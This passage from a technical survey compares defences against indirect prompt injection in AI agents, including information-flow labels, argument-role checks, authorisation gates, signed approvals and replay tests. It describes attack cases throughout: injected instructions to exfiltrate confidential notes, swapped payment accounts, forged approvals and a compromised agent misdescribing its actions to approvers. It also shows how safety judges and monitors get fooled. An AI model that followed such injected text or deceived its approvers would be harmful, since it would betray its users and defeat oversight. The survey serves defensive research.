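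The screener can be wrong, but masking limits the harm. If it wrongly masks the email, the model may fail the task, and if it wrongly keeps the email, the user gets an unnecessary question. Neither mistake lets tainted text into a trusted call, provided the model generates the call from the masked conversation. But the screener processes the attacker's text, so an attacker might get it to mask something the user said, such as a spending limit.

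Attention scores are also a rough guide to which input a tool call depends on. Zhong and colleagues used a small open model to compute them for tool calls made by GPT-4o and Claude. They found that 74% to 86% of the scores for unrelated input were below 0.2, but so were 14% of the scores for input that GPT-4o's calls depended on and 44% of the scores for input that Claude's calls depended on.

NeuroTaint, which Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026) present in *Ghost in the Agent*, estimates influence from the log after a run and doesn't enforce anything. In one of their examples, a web page contains a hidden instruction to rewrite a confidential patient note "in polished analyst language" and include it in a research memo. Because the memo rewords the note, a search for matching text finds nothing. NeuroTaint instead compares embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close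 together. If the content doesn't match, it tests whether the call would still have happened without the suspect text, which is a form of replay check. It also saves labels with the agent's stored memories, so it can connect a report written on Thursday to a document the agent read on Monday.

On TaintBench, a set of 400 scenarios that Cai and colleagues built themselves, NeuroTaint found 93.5% of the real flows, and 92.1% of the flows it reported were real. Because it audits a run only after the run ends, it can't stop a payment the agent makes along the way.

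Cai and colleagues also report that FIDES had a combined score of 0.522 on TaintBench, against NeuroTaint's 0.928. TaintBench measures how well a system explains what caused a call, so the scores are weak evidence about which system would block an attack. In one scenario that Cai and colleagues say FIDES misses, a poisoned search result makes the agent send its findings to an outside address. In the planner that Costa and colleagues describe, a model that had read the search result could make only untrusted calls, and the integrity rule would block this one, although the planner wouldn't explain how the result caused it.

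### Checking each argument against its role

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, describe a user who asks an agent to summarize a web page and email the summary to their boss. The page should determine the body of the email but not the recipient. Their system, PACT, gives every tool a contract that assigns each argument a role. The roles are target (a destination such as a recipient, web address or bank account), command, credential, content, selector (which object to act on) and control (a setting that changes the tool's behavior).

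Every value carries a tag ⟨O, τ, B⟩. O is the set of sources that contributed to it, τ is its level of trust, and B is the set of checks it still has to pass. Trust runs from trusted constants at the top, through the user's words and ordinary tool output, to external content at the bottom. When the agent combines two values, their tags merge:

merge(⟨O₁, τ₁, B₁⟩, ⟨O₂, τ₂, B₂⟩) = ⟨O₁ ∪ O₂, min(τ₁, τ₂), B₁ ∪ B₂⟩

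The result keeps every source and every outstanding check, and takes the lower level of trust. This is the join rule again, except that here a higher τ means more trust. Before a call runs, each value vᵢ must satisfy three conditions:

- τ(vᵢ) ≥ τᵢᵐⁱⁿ, so it has at least the trust that the argument requires.
- O(vᵢ) ∩ Fᵢ = ∅, so none of its sources is on the argument's forbidden list Fᵢ.
- B(vᵢ) ∪ Rᵢ ⊆ Discharged, so it has passed its own outstanding checks and any that the argument requires, Rᵢ.

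In the web page example, PACT's ordinary check accepts the body because it is content, but rejects a recipient taken from the page because the recipient is a target. Marta's account number is also a target and comes from external content, so the check blocks both the legitimate payment and case B. It would let the agent copy the invoice number into the payment's reference field.

FIDES can label a recipient and a message separately, and CaMeL gives its policies a tag for each argument. Fan and colleagues say that both systems judge a whole call at once, which fits neither design. PACT's contribution is a standard set of roles and a way to draft the contracts automatically.

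Fan and colleagues prove that PACT's check is sound if the contracts and tags are right, and PACT made no errors on 17 test scenarios in which they supplied the right tags. In actual use, PACT infers where a value came from by matching text, applying rules of thumb and querying a language model. On 20 real tools, it assigned the right role 87.1% of the time and the right origin 77.4% of the time. In uncertain cases it assigns the more cautious label, so many of its errors are likely to block legitimate work. But Fan and colleagues say the most important remaining failure is giving tool output too much trust.

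### Who may declare a value trusted

Some tasks can't go ahead unless somebody endorses an untrusted value. The agent's model is a poor choice to do this once it has read the untrusted text, because the text may contain an injected instruction to endorse the value.

Kolluri and colleagues leave the decision to the user. Their agent, Prudentia, is built on FIDES and has access to the labels and policies. Before opening a hidden variable, it is meant to explain why it needs the contents and list the calls it expects to make next. It then either asks the user to endorse the contents or opens the variable without endorsement and accepts the taint. If an email lists ten tasks that each need a privileged action, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving all ten actions.

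But a user who endorses that email endorses everything in it. If an attacker has added an eleventh task in text the same color as the background, the agent can carry it out without asking the user. Approving ten calls one by one is tedious, but the user would see the extra call.

PACT allows a narrower kind of endorsement. A trusted procedure can issue a certificate that lists the failed check, the procedure itself, the roles the certificate covers and the highest trust the value may now have. Because the certificate covers only those roles, one that lets an account number serve as a payment target doesn't let the same text serve as a command. The value's tag still records its original sources.

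*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) draws authority only from the user's authenticated request. Its software turns the request into a permission with limits on its purpose, resources, arguments, budget, duration and how far the agent may delegate it. The model's output cannot create or widen a permission. When the model proposes a call, the software freezes the arguments, lists the effects the call would have, and compares them with the permission.

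PACE also traces paths from untrusted or protected data to the proposed call and looks for a way to cut them, which often means blocking the call. In the certified design, PACE-C, the call that runs must keep those paths cut and pass the check on its effects. Li and colleagues tested a looser version, PACE-P, which can restore a blocked call if its effects fall within the user's permission. This works like an endorsement, since the user's request overrides the taint, but there is no longer a proof that untrusted data is cut off from the restored call.

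An experiment with Qwen-3.8-27B on a subset of AgentDojo cases shows why the block on tainted paths was loosened. When the system neither blocked tainted paths nor compared calls with the user's request, 37.4% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 76.8% of tasks. Blocking the paths alone stopped every attack, but completion fell to 13.6%. Comparing calls with the request alone also stopped every attack, and the agent completed 64.6% of tasks.

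PACE can't settle case B this way, because a permission built from the user's request wouldn't include an account number. Endorsing either number requires evidence from another source.

### Counting approvals as well as finished tasks

Kolluri and colleagues argue that the usual comparison is unfair to information-flow control. It sets an agent that has to obey the policy without help against an unprotected agent that may do anything. Many real agents, including coding assistants, ask a person before they take a consequential action. The researchers therefore propose counting the approvals. Let v(τ) be the number of calls in a run τ that break the policy and so need one. They define two measures:

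- Human-in-the-loop load is the sum of v(τ) over all the tasks that the agent completes.
- TCR@k is the share of all tasks that the agent completes with v(τ) ≤ k, that is, with at most k approvals each.

TCR@0 is the share of tasks an agent completes without help, and TCR@∞ is the ordinary completion rate. With o3-mini on AgentDojo, an agent that asked before every consequential call had a TCR@0 of 24.3%. Adding labels to that agent raised its TCR@0 to 35.5%. FIDES reached 50.1% and Prudentia 59.1%. By this measure, the labels save work, but only for users who would otherwise have approved every consequential call.

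With o4-mini, FIDES completed 75.7% of tasks with a total of 36.8 approvals, averaged over five runs, and Prudentia completed 73.2% with 19.2. If each run covered all 97 of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, FIDES required about one approval for every two completed tasks and Prudentia about one for every four. These figures are for a user who is assumed to approve every legitimate call and reject every malicious one. In case B, nothing in the approval request would help the user do that.

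Prudentia also ran on WASP, a benchmark for agents that use a web browser. It needed no approvals and no attack succeeded, while attacks diverted the unprotected agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of runs, depending on the model and website. WASP is a favorable test, though, because its ordinary tasks are posting a comment and upvoting a post, which the agent can do without reading what strangers wrote.

The next table gives results from AgentDojo. Fan and colleagues used version 1 of the benchmark. The figures for Costa and colleagues are simple averages over the four task areas, and those for Li and colleagues give the attack success rate for the most successful group of attacks.

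| Study and model | Defence | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costa and colleagues, GPT-4o | basic planner with policy | 41.9% | 0% |
| | FIDES with policy | 50.0% | 0% |
| Fan and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini | none | 59.8% | 11.1% |
| | FIDES | 55.7% | 11.1% |
| | CaMeL | 30.9% | 0% |
| | PACT | 46.4% | 0% |
| Li and colleagues, gpt-5.6-luna | none | 73.8% | 100% |
| | CaMeL | 57.0% | 36.1% |
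| | PACE-P | 72.1% | 8.1% |

Only figures from the same study can be compared. FIDES stopped every attack when its designers ran it, but in Fan and colleagues' version it did no better than no defence. CaMeL let through no attacks in one study and over a third of the strongest group in another, which is hard to reconcile with its design. The models, attacks and policies all differed between studies, and in both cases researchers with a competing system had set up the older system.

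Fan and colleagues' security figures also rest on few cases. They used 27 attacker goals, and the 11.1% success rate means that 3 succeeded against the unprotected agent, which resisted the other 24. Their results are better evidence of how many tasks a defense stops the agent from completing. CaMeL roughly halved the number of completed tasks in their tests, whereas *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's performance on AgentDojo as comparable to that of an undefended agent.

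Li and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, in which a search program kept rewriting the injected text. The attack succeeded on 21 of 30 targets without a defence and on none with PACE-P. With so few targets, the true success rate against PACE-P could still be as high as about 11%. All the targets were outside what the user had authorised, so the test didn't include attacks like case B, where the request leaves the crucial value open.

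### What developers have released

Ross McKerchar wrote in *Inside the lethal trifecta*, a May 2026 article for the security company Sophos, that no mainstream agent harness (the software that runs the loop around a model) had adopted CaMeL or the dual-model pattern. He named Claude Code, Cursor, Hermes, GitHub Copilot Agent and Gemini CLI.

The experimental release of FIDES, which Microsoft announced on 20 May, includes the dual-model pattern and by default hides untrusted tool results from the main model. Developers pay for a second model call, and the main model works from summaries instead of the original text. The quarantined model can answer only one question at a time, with no follow-up.

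A later Microsoft post, *Information-flow control*, describes experimental support in GitHub Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent. Users have to switch it on, and it covers only selected tools. It keeps one label for the whole conversation, as the basic planner does, so it has the same over-tainting problem. It brings information-flow control to a widely used product, but not the dual-model pattern that McKerchar found missing.

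GitHub's tool server now supplies some of the labels. It marks files and issues from public repositories as public and untrusted, and those from private repositories as private and trusted. This rule is easy to apply, but a stranger's bug report gets labeled trusted as soon as an employee pastes it into a private repository.

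## Evidence that the user authorised the action

Information-flow control treats Marta's account number and the attacker's alike because both came from the same untrusted email. Before a call runs, an authorisation check in software outside the model looks for a trusted source that supports the call and each argument that determines where money or data will go. The user's request supports a payment to Marta, but the account number needs support from another trusted source, such as a supplier register.

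### What makes evidence good enough

If the payment software accepts a record as proof that the user approved a payment, an attacker could get around this check in several ways. To block each one, the record has to meet a condition.

The attacker could write the record, for example by adding a line to the email that says the finance department has approved a new account. The evidence must therefore come from a source that neither the attacker nor the agent can write to, since an agent that follows an injection will write what the attacker wants. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) recounts a case in which two agents rightly distrusted an email sent in their owner's name. They then asked the owner's Discord account, which the attacker might also have controlled, to confirm its own identity.

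The attacker could also apply a genuine approval to a different payment. "You may pay Marta" would cover both account numbers in case B, so the evidence has to specify the exact arguments. European payment rules already require the code a payer enters to be valid only for the amount and payee that the payer saw. *CONTINUITY* (2026) applies the idea to agents, with a credential that ties one value from one source to one field of one action, such as the amount on an invoice to the amount field of a payment. The credential contains a digest of the value, a short fingerprint that changes if the value changes. The checking software computes the digest of the amount in the proposed payment and compares the two, so a credential for 400 euros doesn't cover a payment of 4,000.

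An approval can also go out of date, for example if the user approves the invoice and then cancels the order. The evidence needs an expiry time, or a version number for the records behind it, so that the software can reject the evidence once those records change.

Finally, the attacker could have the agent make an approved payment twice. *Agenra* (2026), which describes a language for writing agent permissions, includes a theorem that rules this out for calls that need approval. Each such call uses up its own permit, which must match the call's exact operation and arguments. The permit stays used up even if the tool fails. This is sensible for payments, because the connection could drop after the bank accepts one. The agent would then see a failure, and a second attempt would pay twice.

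Let c be the proposed call with its arguments, H the digest function, and R everything that the agent or the attacker can write to. A permission e then supports c if

issuer(e) ∉ R, digest(e) = H(c), now < expiry(e), and e is unused.

A register entry can support the same account number in many payments. Only the permission to make a payment has to expire after one use.

### Context-to-Execution Integrity

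In *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) describes CXI, a system that applies all these conditions to a tool call. It is designed to prevent what he calls authority laundering, in which text that should only inform a decision ends up determining it. For example, the log of an automated software test may show which file failed, but it shouldn't determine which database command the agent runs or whether a change is marked as approved.

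CXI distinguishes three ways of handling a value:

- A **protected field** is a part of the call that selects, authorises or directs an effect, such as the tool, the recipient or the approval status.
- A **typed release** lets one checked value pass from untrusted text into one named protected field. It is a narrow form of endorsement, much like a PACT certificate.
- An **opaque data slot** holds copied untrusted text, such as a quotation in a comment. The text authorises nothing, and it counts as untrusted again if another agent or program reads it and can act on it.

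Write W for untrusted text, X for a protected field and D for a typed release made for that field. The rule is

W ↛ X unless W → D → X.

In Marta's case, the amount and the account number would be protected fields. A model could extract the account number from the email, but the number would stay untrusted until ordinary code checked it and issued a release for the account field. The code could, for instance, check the number against a supplier register.

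CXI tracks what influenced a value as well as where its characters came from. For example, the name of a payment tool always comes from a trusted list, but if an injected line caused the model to choose that tool, CXI counts the choice as untrusted. It treats the decision to make or repeat a call the same way.

A model that has read the email therefore can't fill in the protected fields. If developers run the model on their own machines, CXI can generate each protected field separately, from a prompt that contains only trusted information and the releases for that field. If they use a model through a company's online service, CXI separates the step that reads the email from the step that fills in the fields, much as the dual-model pattern does. CXI can then control what the model receives, but can't inspect what happens inside the model.

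The gate is ordinary deterministic code. It handles a proposed call as follows:

1. It converts the call into a standard form, the action manifest.
2. For each protected field, it checks that every influence is either trusted or covered by a release for that field, and that at least one of them supports the exact value.
3. If an argument contains code, a command or a change to a file, it works out what the call would do and compares this with the effect that trusted code authorised.
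4. It looks for a permission to make this call now.
5. It spends that permission and receives a lease for one execution.
6. It runs the call with the lease.

Step 3 is necessary because the same edit can have different effects on two versions of a program. All the evidence refers to the digest of one manifest, so if anyone changes the call after the checks, the digest no longer matches and the call fails.

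Santos-Grueiro built 20 attack cases to exercise different parts of the design. A simplified check that looked only at the roles of arguments, much as PACT does, stopped 12 of them. A version that checked fields but didn't keep track of spent permissions stopped 10. The full gate stopped all 20 and let through all six legitimate cases. This shows that the parts do different jobs, but not how often each attack would occur, because he chose the cases to test those parts.

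In a larger test, coding agents worked on 400 repository tasks. They completed 231 safely, and no unauthorised call ran. In 73 of the other runs, the software couldn't parse the model's output. In 61, the proposed effect had no authorisation, and some of these may have been false blocks. In the remaining 35, the call ran but the task failed. Santos-Grueiro also ran 720 AgentDojo episodes and found no unauthorised calls among the 204 that the gate admitted. The agents completed 199 tasks safely, but this total combines six defence conditions, so it doesn't measure CXI's benign utility.

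He tested separately for false blocks on 100 scripted workflows with 270 steps, and the gate blocked none of the legitimate steps. However, he had already written those workflows' needs into the policy. In an audit of 40 tasks, all passed the gate, but only 29 met the requirements without further review.

The zeros also depend on the policy, because a call counts as unauthorised only if it breaks one of the rules. When Santos-Grueiro audited his own rules for 24 tool operations, he found 18 faults, nine of them severe. They included approvals in natural language and unprotected fields that could change an effect. He fixed them, but a company that wrote its own rules could easily make the same mistakes.

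### Reading the record instead of the agent's account

CXI needs a source of trusted facts. In *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026), the software that runs the agent's tools, called the host, reads these facts directly from the company's records.

In the LEANGUARD example, a customer of an online shop wants to exchange an item. A tool output contains an injected instruction to charge the price difference to the attacker's gift card, and a claim that the customer has already approved this. An unguarded agent makes the charge. LEANGUARD checks the shop's database and finds that the gift card isn't on the customer's account. It also finds no confirmation in its own event log. It denies the call and returns the list of failed rules to the agent. The agent then asks the customer, who confirms the exchange on a trusted screen, and the corrected call goes through.

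The forged note has no effect because LEANGUARD never treats text in a tool output as evidence. To succeed, the attacker would have to change the database or the log. The customer's confirmation covers only the exact exchange, arguments and database version that the customer saw, and it can be used only once. LEANGUARD records the call before running it and keeps that record if the outcome is unknown, so the agent can't simply try again.

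A call runs only if it satisfies this rule:

allow ⇔ some permit holds ∧ every requirement holds ∧ no prohibition applies ∧ no check fails with an error

The last condition deals with missing data. Suppose a rule allows a refund unless the record marks the order as already refunded. If the refund status is missing, a carelessly written program could treat the order as not refunded and pay. LEANGUARD treats the missing field as an error and denies the call.

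Sankar and colleagues prove in Lean that the program's decisions match the formal meaning of its rules. The proof doesn't show that the rules match the company's written policy. A language model drafted the rules from that policy, and the researchers corrected them by hand.

Tests of LEANGUARD used five Qwen models on τ²-bench, where agents serve simulated customers of a shop, an airline and a telephone company. Across 1,390 unguarded runs, the agents made at least 33 calls that the rules forbid. With LEANGUARD they made none. Task completion fell from 72.7% to 68.9% when a denial gave no reason, and to 70.9% when it named the failed rule, a drop small enough to be due to chance. At least 164 of the 1,702 blocked calls broke only rules that were stricter than the benchmark's own policy, and these are best counted as false blocks. The customer's confirmations came from another model that imitated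 the trusted screen, and some were wrong.

On DTap, a benchmark with real attacks, LEANGUARD reduced the success rate of indirect prompt injections from 22.3% to 3.8%, but the completion of ordinary tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. This was mainly because Sankar and colleagues gave the agents permission to read but not to write, so many legitimate actions failed along with the attacks. In the telephone company's tasks, which rarely require writing, completion stayed at about 75%. The DTap results therefore don't show whether LEANGUARD can approve a legitimate payment and refuse an injected one in the same system. τ²-bench doesn't show this either, because it includes legitimate writes but no attacker.

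### Certificates for what is on a screen

Some agents work from screenshots and web pages and have no database to query. They can misread a page even when nobody attacks them. An agent that misreads a digit in an invoice then makes a wrong payment, and a filter that looks for malicious instructions does not catch the error.

Zhang, Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Hallucination as Exploit*, propose evidence-carrying agents. The model may propose an action, but separate programs have to certify the facts that make it safe. One program reads the page's underlying structure, another recognises text in the image, and a third reads the accessibility tree, the description of the page that browsers provide for screen readers. Each certificate records a type and value, the place on the screen, the source, the program that issued it, a confidence score, a time and a trust label.

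Each kind of action requires certain facts. For a click, the button must exist at the click's coordinates, fit the task and come from a safe source. For an email, the recipient must be trusted, the text must reflect the user's intention and the user must be allowed to send the attachment. The gate allows the action if certificates cover every required fact. It can ask the user if some evidence is missing and the action is reversible, and it blocks the action if the evidence contradicts it or the required source is missing.

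Zhang and colleagues derive a limit on how often a false claim can get an action through:

Pr(wrongly allowed) ≤ δ_schema + δ_impl + Σ εₚ

Here δ_schema is the chance that the list omits a necessary fact, δ_impl is the chance that a software fault bypasses the gate, and εₚ is the chance that a verifier wrongly certifies the unsupported fact p. Suppose the list omits a necessary fact 1% of the time, the software has no faults, and the action rests on two unsupported facts that the verifiers wrongly certify 1% and 2% of the time. The limit is then 1% + 0% + 1% + 2% = 4%.

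The terms can be large. When GPT-5.4 wrote the lists for 12 new tools, it found only 46% of the conditions that experts had specified, though further repair and a final check by an expert brought this to 100%. Verifiers also make mistakes that an attacker can exploit, such as accepting a web address that replaces a Latin letter with a look-alike from another alphabet. In tests on the verifiers, 15% of 1,500 attacks got past the gate, but after four fixes, none of 1,700 did. When Zhang and colleagues removed the fix for look-alike letters in images, all 100 attacks of that kind succeeded again.

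They then ran the whole system on 200 constructed tasks, where it allowed none of the 140 unsafe actions and completed all 60 legitimate tasks. In a smaller browser test with 120 tasks, it also allowed no unsafe action, but it completed only 85.7% of the legitimate tasks. When the gate relied on one verifier instead of several, 40% of the attacks based on false claims got through. Extra verifiers help less if the attacker controls everything they read.

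These certificates wouldn't be enough in case B, because the altered account number is in the email and a text reader can correctly certify that it is there. That certificate protects the payment against a misread digit, but to show that the account belongs to Marta, the gate would need a certificate from a source outside the email.

### When a model judges the authorisation

Whoever writes the rules has to anticipate what a task will require. A user who asks an agent to send Alice "the quarterly report" doesn't know which file the search will find. A language model can judge whether an unexpected step serves the request, and a classifier can learn to do the same from examples. But if either one reads the attacker's text, the text can influence its judgement just as it influenced the agent. In an email, an attacker can give a false reason for a payment or claim that the user has already agreed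 to it.

Zhang and colleagues tried GPT-5.4 as a safety judge on 500 of their tasks, and it let through 99.25% of the unsafe actions. The strongest version of this judge, which deliberated over several turns, still let through 79.27% and completed only 71% of the legitimate tasks. Another judge, which applied stricter rules about whose instructions to trust, blocked all 40 ordinary unsafe actions but allowed 7 of 30 written to exploit its reasoning, for example with plausible web addresses. Zhang and colleagues were testing rivals to their own system, so their figures may not represent the best possible judge. The stricter judge's results are still informative because the attack worked better when it targeted how the judge decided whom to trust.

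*ToolFence* limits what its models read. Before the agent sees any outside text, one model converts the user's request into permissions. Each permission covers one tool and states where each argument may come from:

- An *attested* value must match the user's request or a trusted record that the host supplied before the run.
- A *derived* value must appear in the output of a specified tool, such as the one that opened the invoice.
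- A *free* value has no such restriction, because it doesn't affect who receives or may do anything.

A rule-based monitor then compares each proposed call with these permissions. For Marta's invoice, the result depends on whether the permission calls for an attested or a derived account number. If the permission allows the number to come from Marta's email, the monitor rejects a number from a different message but accepts the altered number in case B. If the permission requires a match with the supplier register, the monitor blocks the call in case B.

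When a step has no permission, a separate model reviews the proposed call. It sees the exact arguments, which an attacker may have chosen, but not the agent's conversation. If it approves, the software adds a permission and the monitor checks the call again.

ToolFence's developers reported these results with Qwen3-max:

| Benchmark and type of attack | Attacks that succeeded, no defence | Attacks that succeeded, ToolFence | Ordinary tasks completed, no defence | Ordinary tasks completed, ToolFence |
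|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, text in tool outputs | 21.2% | 0.0% | 66.3% | 64.3% |
| ASB, tool outputs and stored memories | 40.2% | 4.2% | 71.5% | 67.2% |
| MCPTox, tool descriptions | 38.1% | 6.1% | 67.2% | 65.4% |
| AgentLAB, attacks spread over many steps | 76.3% | 29.4% | 62.4% | 61.1% |

Almost 30% of attacks still succeeded on AgentLAB, where the harmful step follows a chain of apparently legitimate ones. The AgentDojo results alone would suggest that the problem is solved. The AgentDojo test did include attacks like case B, which keep the expected tool and change an argument, in 85 of its 609 combinations.

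*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) describes SARA, which gives models a larger part in the decision. One model turns the user's request into a contract that sets the limits of the task. Another, without access to the request, checks whether each tool output urges an action, but doesn't have to decide whether the text is malicious. For example, SARA treats an email address in a list of contacts as ordinary data, but if the text says "forward the report to this address", the address goes on a list of values that outside text proposed for an action.

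Once text urging an action has appeared in a tool output, SARA reviews every later call with outside effects. It checks whether the call serves the user's goal, whether earlier authorised steps led to it, and whether each argument has support. A value on the list can't gain support just by reappearing in a later search result, so an attacker can't make an address seem confirmed by planting it in two places.

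In Case B, the outcome depends on the invoice's wording. If the invoice reads "Please pay into this account", SARA should put the number on its list, and by its rules the number lacks support because the user never gave it. The legitimate payment therefore fails along with the altered one. If the invoice only prints the number and nothing else in the run urges an action, SARA skips the full review and both payments go through.

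In the main tests, SARA cut attack success on AgentDojo from 15.79% to 0.06% with GPT-4o-mini and from 33.28% to 0.62% with Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite. On AgentDyn, whose tasks depend more on information found during the run, it cut the rate from 16.07% to 0.17% with GPT-4o-mini and from 30.91% to 0.63% with Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite. Under attack, the agents completed at least as many tasks with SARA as without it. These are strong results over 8,730 attacked runs per model, but the attacks used four standard phrasings, none of them written to fool SARA's own models.

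PROVISO replaces the written rule with a learned one. Yan and colleagues train a small neural network on examples of good and bad outcomes. It receives the trusted information, the outside text, the proposed action and an alternative, each marked with its role, so that a sentence from the user is represented differently from the same sentence in an email. When the alternative is to refuse, the network estimates the probability p that the action is unsafe and blocks it if p exceeds a threshold τ. They choose τ on separate data, and lowering it blocks more attacks but also more legitimate work.

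On AgentDojo, the alternative is a second complete attempt at the task. Yan and colleagues run both attempts in copies of the environment, and PROVISO chooses which to carry out for real. The agent therefore doesn't have to abandon a task because the first attempt went wrong. However, the method needs an environment that the developer can copy and restore, which a bank wouldn't offer.

Yan and colleagues report that no other defence they tested beat PROVISO on both security and usefulness. Its clearest gains were on other tasks. Its F1 score, which combines the share of real threats found with the share of alarms that were correct, was 13.84 points higher than the best alternative's for detecting malicious skills and 7.07 points higher for detecting unsafe tool calls. PROVISO learns to take the source into account, but nothing forces it to reject an unsupported recipient. Since it also processes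 the outside text, an attacker could search for wording that lowers p. In case B, it would have no basis for choosing between the two account numbers unless the trusted information included the right one.

All these systems use language models somewhere, including LEANGUARD, whose rules began as a model's draft. Such a system is safer when the model does its work before any outside text arrives and ordinary code compares the result with the proposed call.

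### A person's approval as evidence

A user's approval can supply what the original request left out, but it has to meet the same conditions as other evidence. Kodathala and colleagues argue that approval counts only if a compromised agent can't produce it and it covers exactly the action that runs.

A "yes" in the agent's chat doesn't show that the user authorised the action, because the agent writes the question and may be able to write the answer. Asking on the user's phone isn't enough if the agent still writes the question. Kodathala and colleagues give an example in which a user asks an agent to email a report to the user's boss. The compromised agent adds a hidden copy to an outside address and describes the rest of the email truthfully. The researchers showed this description to 15 language models acting as approvers, and all 15 approved it. All 15 refused when they were then shown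 a card made from the actual call, which listed both recipients.

Their own system, ASU, works like this:

1. A gateway on a separate machine receives the proposed call and writes a standard description of everything it would do.
2. The gateway makes the approval card from that description. The agent's explanation appears only in a box marked as untrusted.
3. The user's phone signs a digest of the description with a passkey, a secret key that the agent can't reach.
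4. The gateway runs the call it stored, so the agent can't substitute another after the approval.

Kodathala and colleagues audited ten agent runtimes, the programs that run an agent's tools and handle approvals. In four of the eight runtimes where they could check, an action could be changed after the user approved it. They were able to test seven for a limit on how many requests an agent could send during a run, and none had one.

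In simulations with an approver that compares the card with the task, false descriptions succeeded 54% of the time when the agent wrote the card and 3% when the gateway did. The 15 language models caught 30% of attacks with the agent's description and 98% with the gateway's card. They also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material. No people took part, so these figures don't measure how carefully a busy user would read the card. An agent that flooded a simulated person with requests still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time.

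Confirming on the separate phone made no measurable difference compared with confirming through trusted software on the agent's own machine. This is useful for developers who can't give every user a second device. But the phone is meant to protect against an attacker who has taken over the whole machine and could falsify a confirmation there.

### Marta's account number, with and without a register

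Suppose the firm keeps a supplier register that the agent can read but not change, and the payment gate requires the account number to match the one in the register. The user's request authorises one payment to Marta. The table shows what happens in several situations.

| Situation | What the register shows | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Honest invoice | the account matches | the payment runs |
| Case B | the account differs | the gate blocks the payment |
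| Marta has changed banks | the account differs | the gate blocks an honest payment |
| An attacker raises the amount | the account matches | the payment runs, unless another record limits the amount |
| Marta is a new supplier | there is no entry | the gate has no evidence for either number |

Checking the register distinguishes the genuine invoice from case B, which the labels couldn't do, and the result doesn't depend on how convincing the email is. But the register can confirm only the account number, so the gate would need something like a purchase order to check the amount.

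When Marta changes banks, the gate receives the same input as in case B, so someone has to find out which case it is. If the agent can update the register from her email, the attacker can change the register and then the payment. The update therefore needs its own evidence, and so does the first entry for a new supplier.

Other records can sometimes replace the register. The bank's history may show which account the firm paid last time. For a refund, the shop already knows how the customer paid. Sankar and colleagues searched for permitted alternatives to 252 calls that LEANGUARD had denied because of a wrong argument. They found one for 88 of the calls, and 64 of these alternatives sent a refund to the original payment method.

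If no such record exists, the gate can block the payment or ask the user. A card like ASU's would ensure that the firm pays the account on the card, but the user still has to call Marta to check that the account is hers. Her phone number should come from the signed contract or an earlier meeting, because the one on the invoice may be the attacker's.

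## Running the step again to see what caused the call

A replay check reruns the agent's step with one input changed to see whether the model still proposes the same call. Some of the dependency screening that assigns labels works similarly, but the result of a replay check determines whether the call runs.

He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, reject simply asking the agent why it proposed the call, because a model that has followed an injection can also invent a good reason for the call. They also doubt that a filter will recognise the injection. In one of their examples, the injected text describes a company protocol that requires anyone who adds a new colleague to Slack to also send all the Slack messages to an outside website. The text contains no phrase like "ignore previous instructions", and it got past PromptArmor, a defence that asks a language model to remove injected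 instructions.

Replays are dry runs, so the software records the proposed call without executing it. Everything except the changed input has to stay the same. If the model chose every step again from the beginning, it might search the mailbox differently, and after a few steps the two runs could differ for reasons unrelated to the email. AttriGuard therefore copies the agent's past actions into the replay and has the model generate only the next one.

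### Two opposite tests

*MELON* (2025) describes a test that hides the user's request. At each step, the software does the following:

1. It replaces the request with a neutral prompt that normally needs no tools, and puts all the tool outputs so far into one block of text.
2. It asks the model what to do next and adds any proposed calls to a list.
3. It compares the calls in the real run with that list, and raises an alarm if sim(c, h) > θ for any real call c and listed call h.

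Here sim measures how similar two calls are, and θ is a threshold. The list keeps calls from earlier steps, so a call in the real run can still match one that the replay made earlier. In case A, the replay contains no request to pay anyone, but the email still asks for the contracts. If the model proposes to forward them, the request to do so must have come from the email.

AttriGuard keeps the user's request and weakens the instructions in the tool output. A language model rewrites the output in up to three ways:

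- It turns structured data, which can look like a tool call, into ordinary sentences that state the same facts.
- It turns commands into reports, so "You should send the report" becomes a statement that the text says the report should be sent.
- It weakens the reasons given for an action, so a payment that was "required" becomes one that the text claims is relevant.

A call survives if the replay proposes the same tool with the same arguments. If only the arguments differ, another model judges whether the call still fits the user's request, since two runs may word a summary differently. AttriGuard blocks any call that doesn't survive and tells the agent to continue with the user's task.

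MELON therefore treats a call that reappears in the replay as a sign of an attack, while AttriGuard treats it as evidence that the call is legitimate. If the model happens to propose nothing in the replay, MELON misses an attack, while AttriGuard blocks a legitimate call.

He and colleagues define the quantity that AttriGuard tries to estimate as the control effect:

CE(c) = log p(c) − log p⁰(c)

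Here p(c) is the probability that the model proposes call c after reading the original output, and p⁰(c) is the probability when the output still supplies facts but no longer steers the agent. If the probability of forwarding the contracts is 0.90 with the original email and 0.01 without its steering, the control effect is ln(0.90/0.01) ≈ 4.5. If the probability of the payment to Marta falls from 0.95 to 0.90, the control effect is only about 0.05. Commercial model services usually don't provide these probabilities, so AttriGuard checks only whether the call reappears.

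### CausalArmor's attribution score

Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, get around the missing probabilities by having a smaller open model calculate them. When the agent proposes a privileged action, CausalArmor removes the user's request, and then each tool output in turn, to see how much less likely the action becomes. For a proposed call Y in a conversation C, the score of a piece of text X is

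Δ_X(Y; C) = log P(Y | C) − log P(Y | C without X).

CausalArmor divides this by the number of tokens in Y, so that long calls don't get higher scores just for being long. Write Δ̄_S for the resulting score of a tool output S and Δ̄_U for that of the user's request. CausalArmor flags S if

Δ̄_S > Δ̄_U − τ.

The default is τ = 0, which flags any output that contributed more than the request did. A higher τ flags more outputs. The following numbers are invented, for two calls of 20 tokens each:

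| | Case A: forward the contracts | Honest payment to Marta |
|---|---|---|
| log P with the whole conversation | −2 | −2 |
| log P without the user's request | −3 | −32 |
| log P without Marta's email | −42 | −24 |
| Score of the request | 1 ÷ 20 = 0.05 | 30 ÷ 20 = 1.5 |
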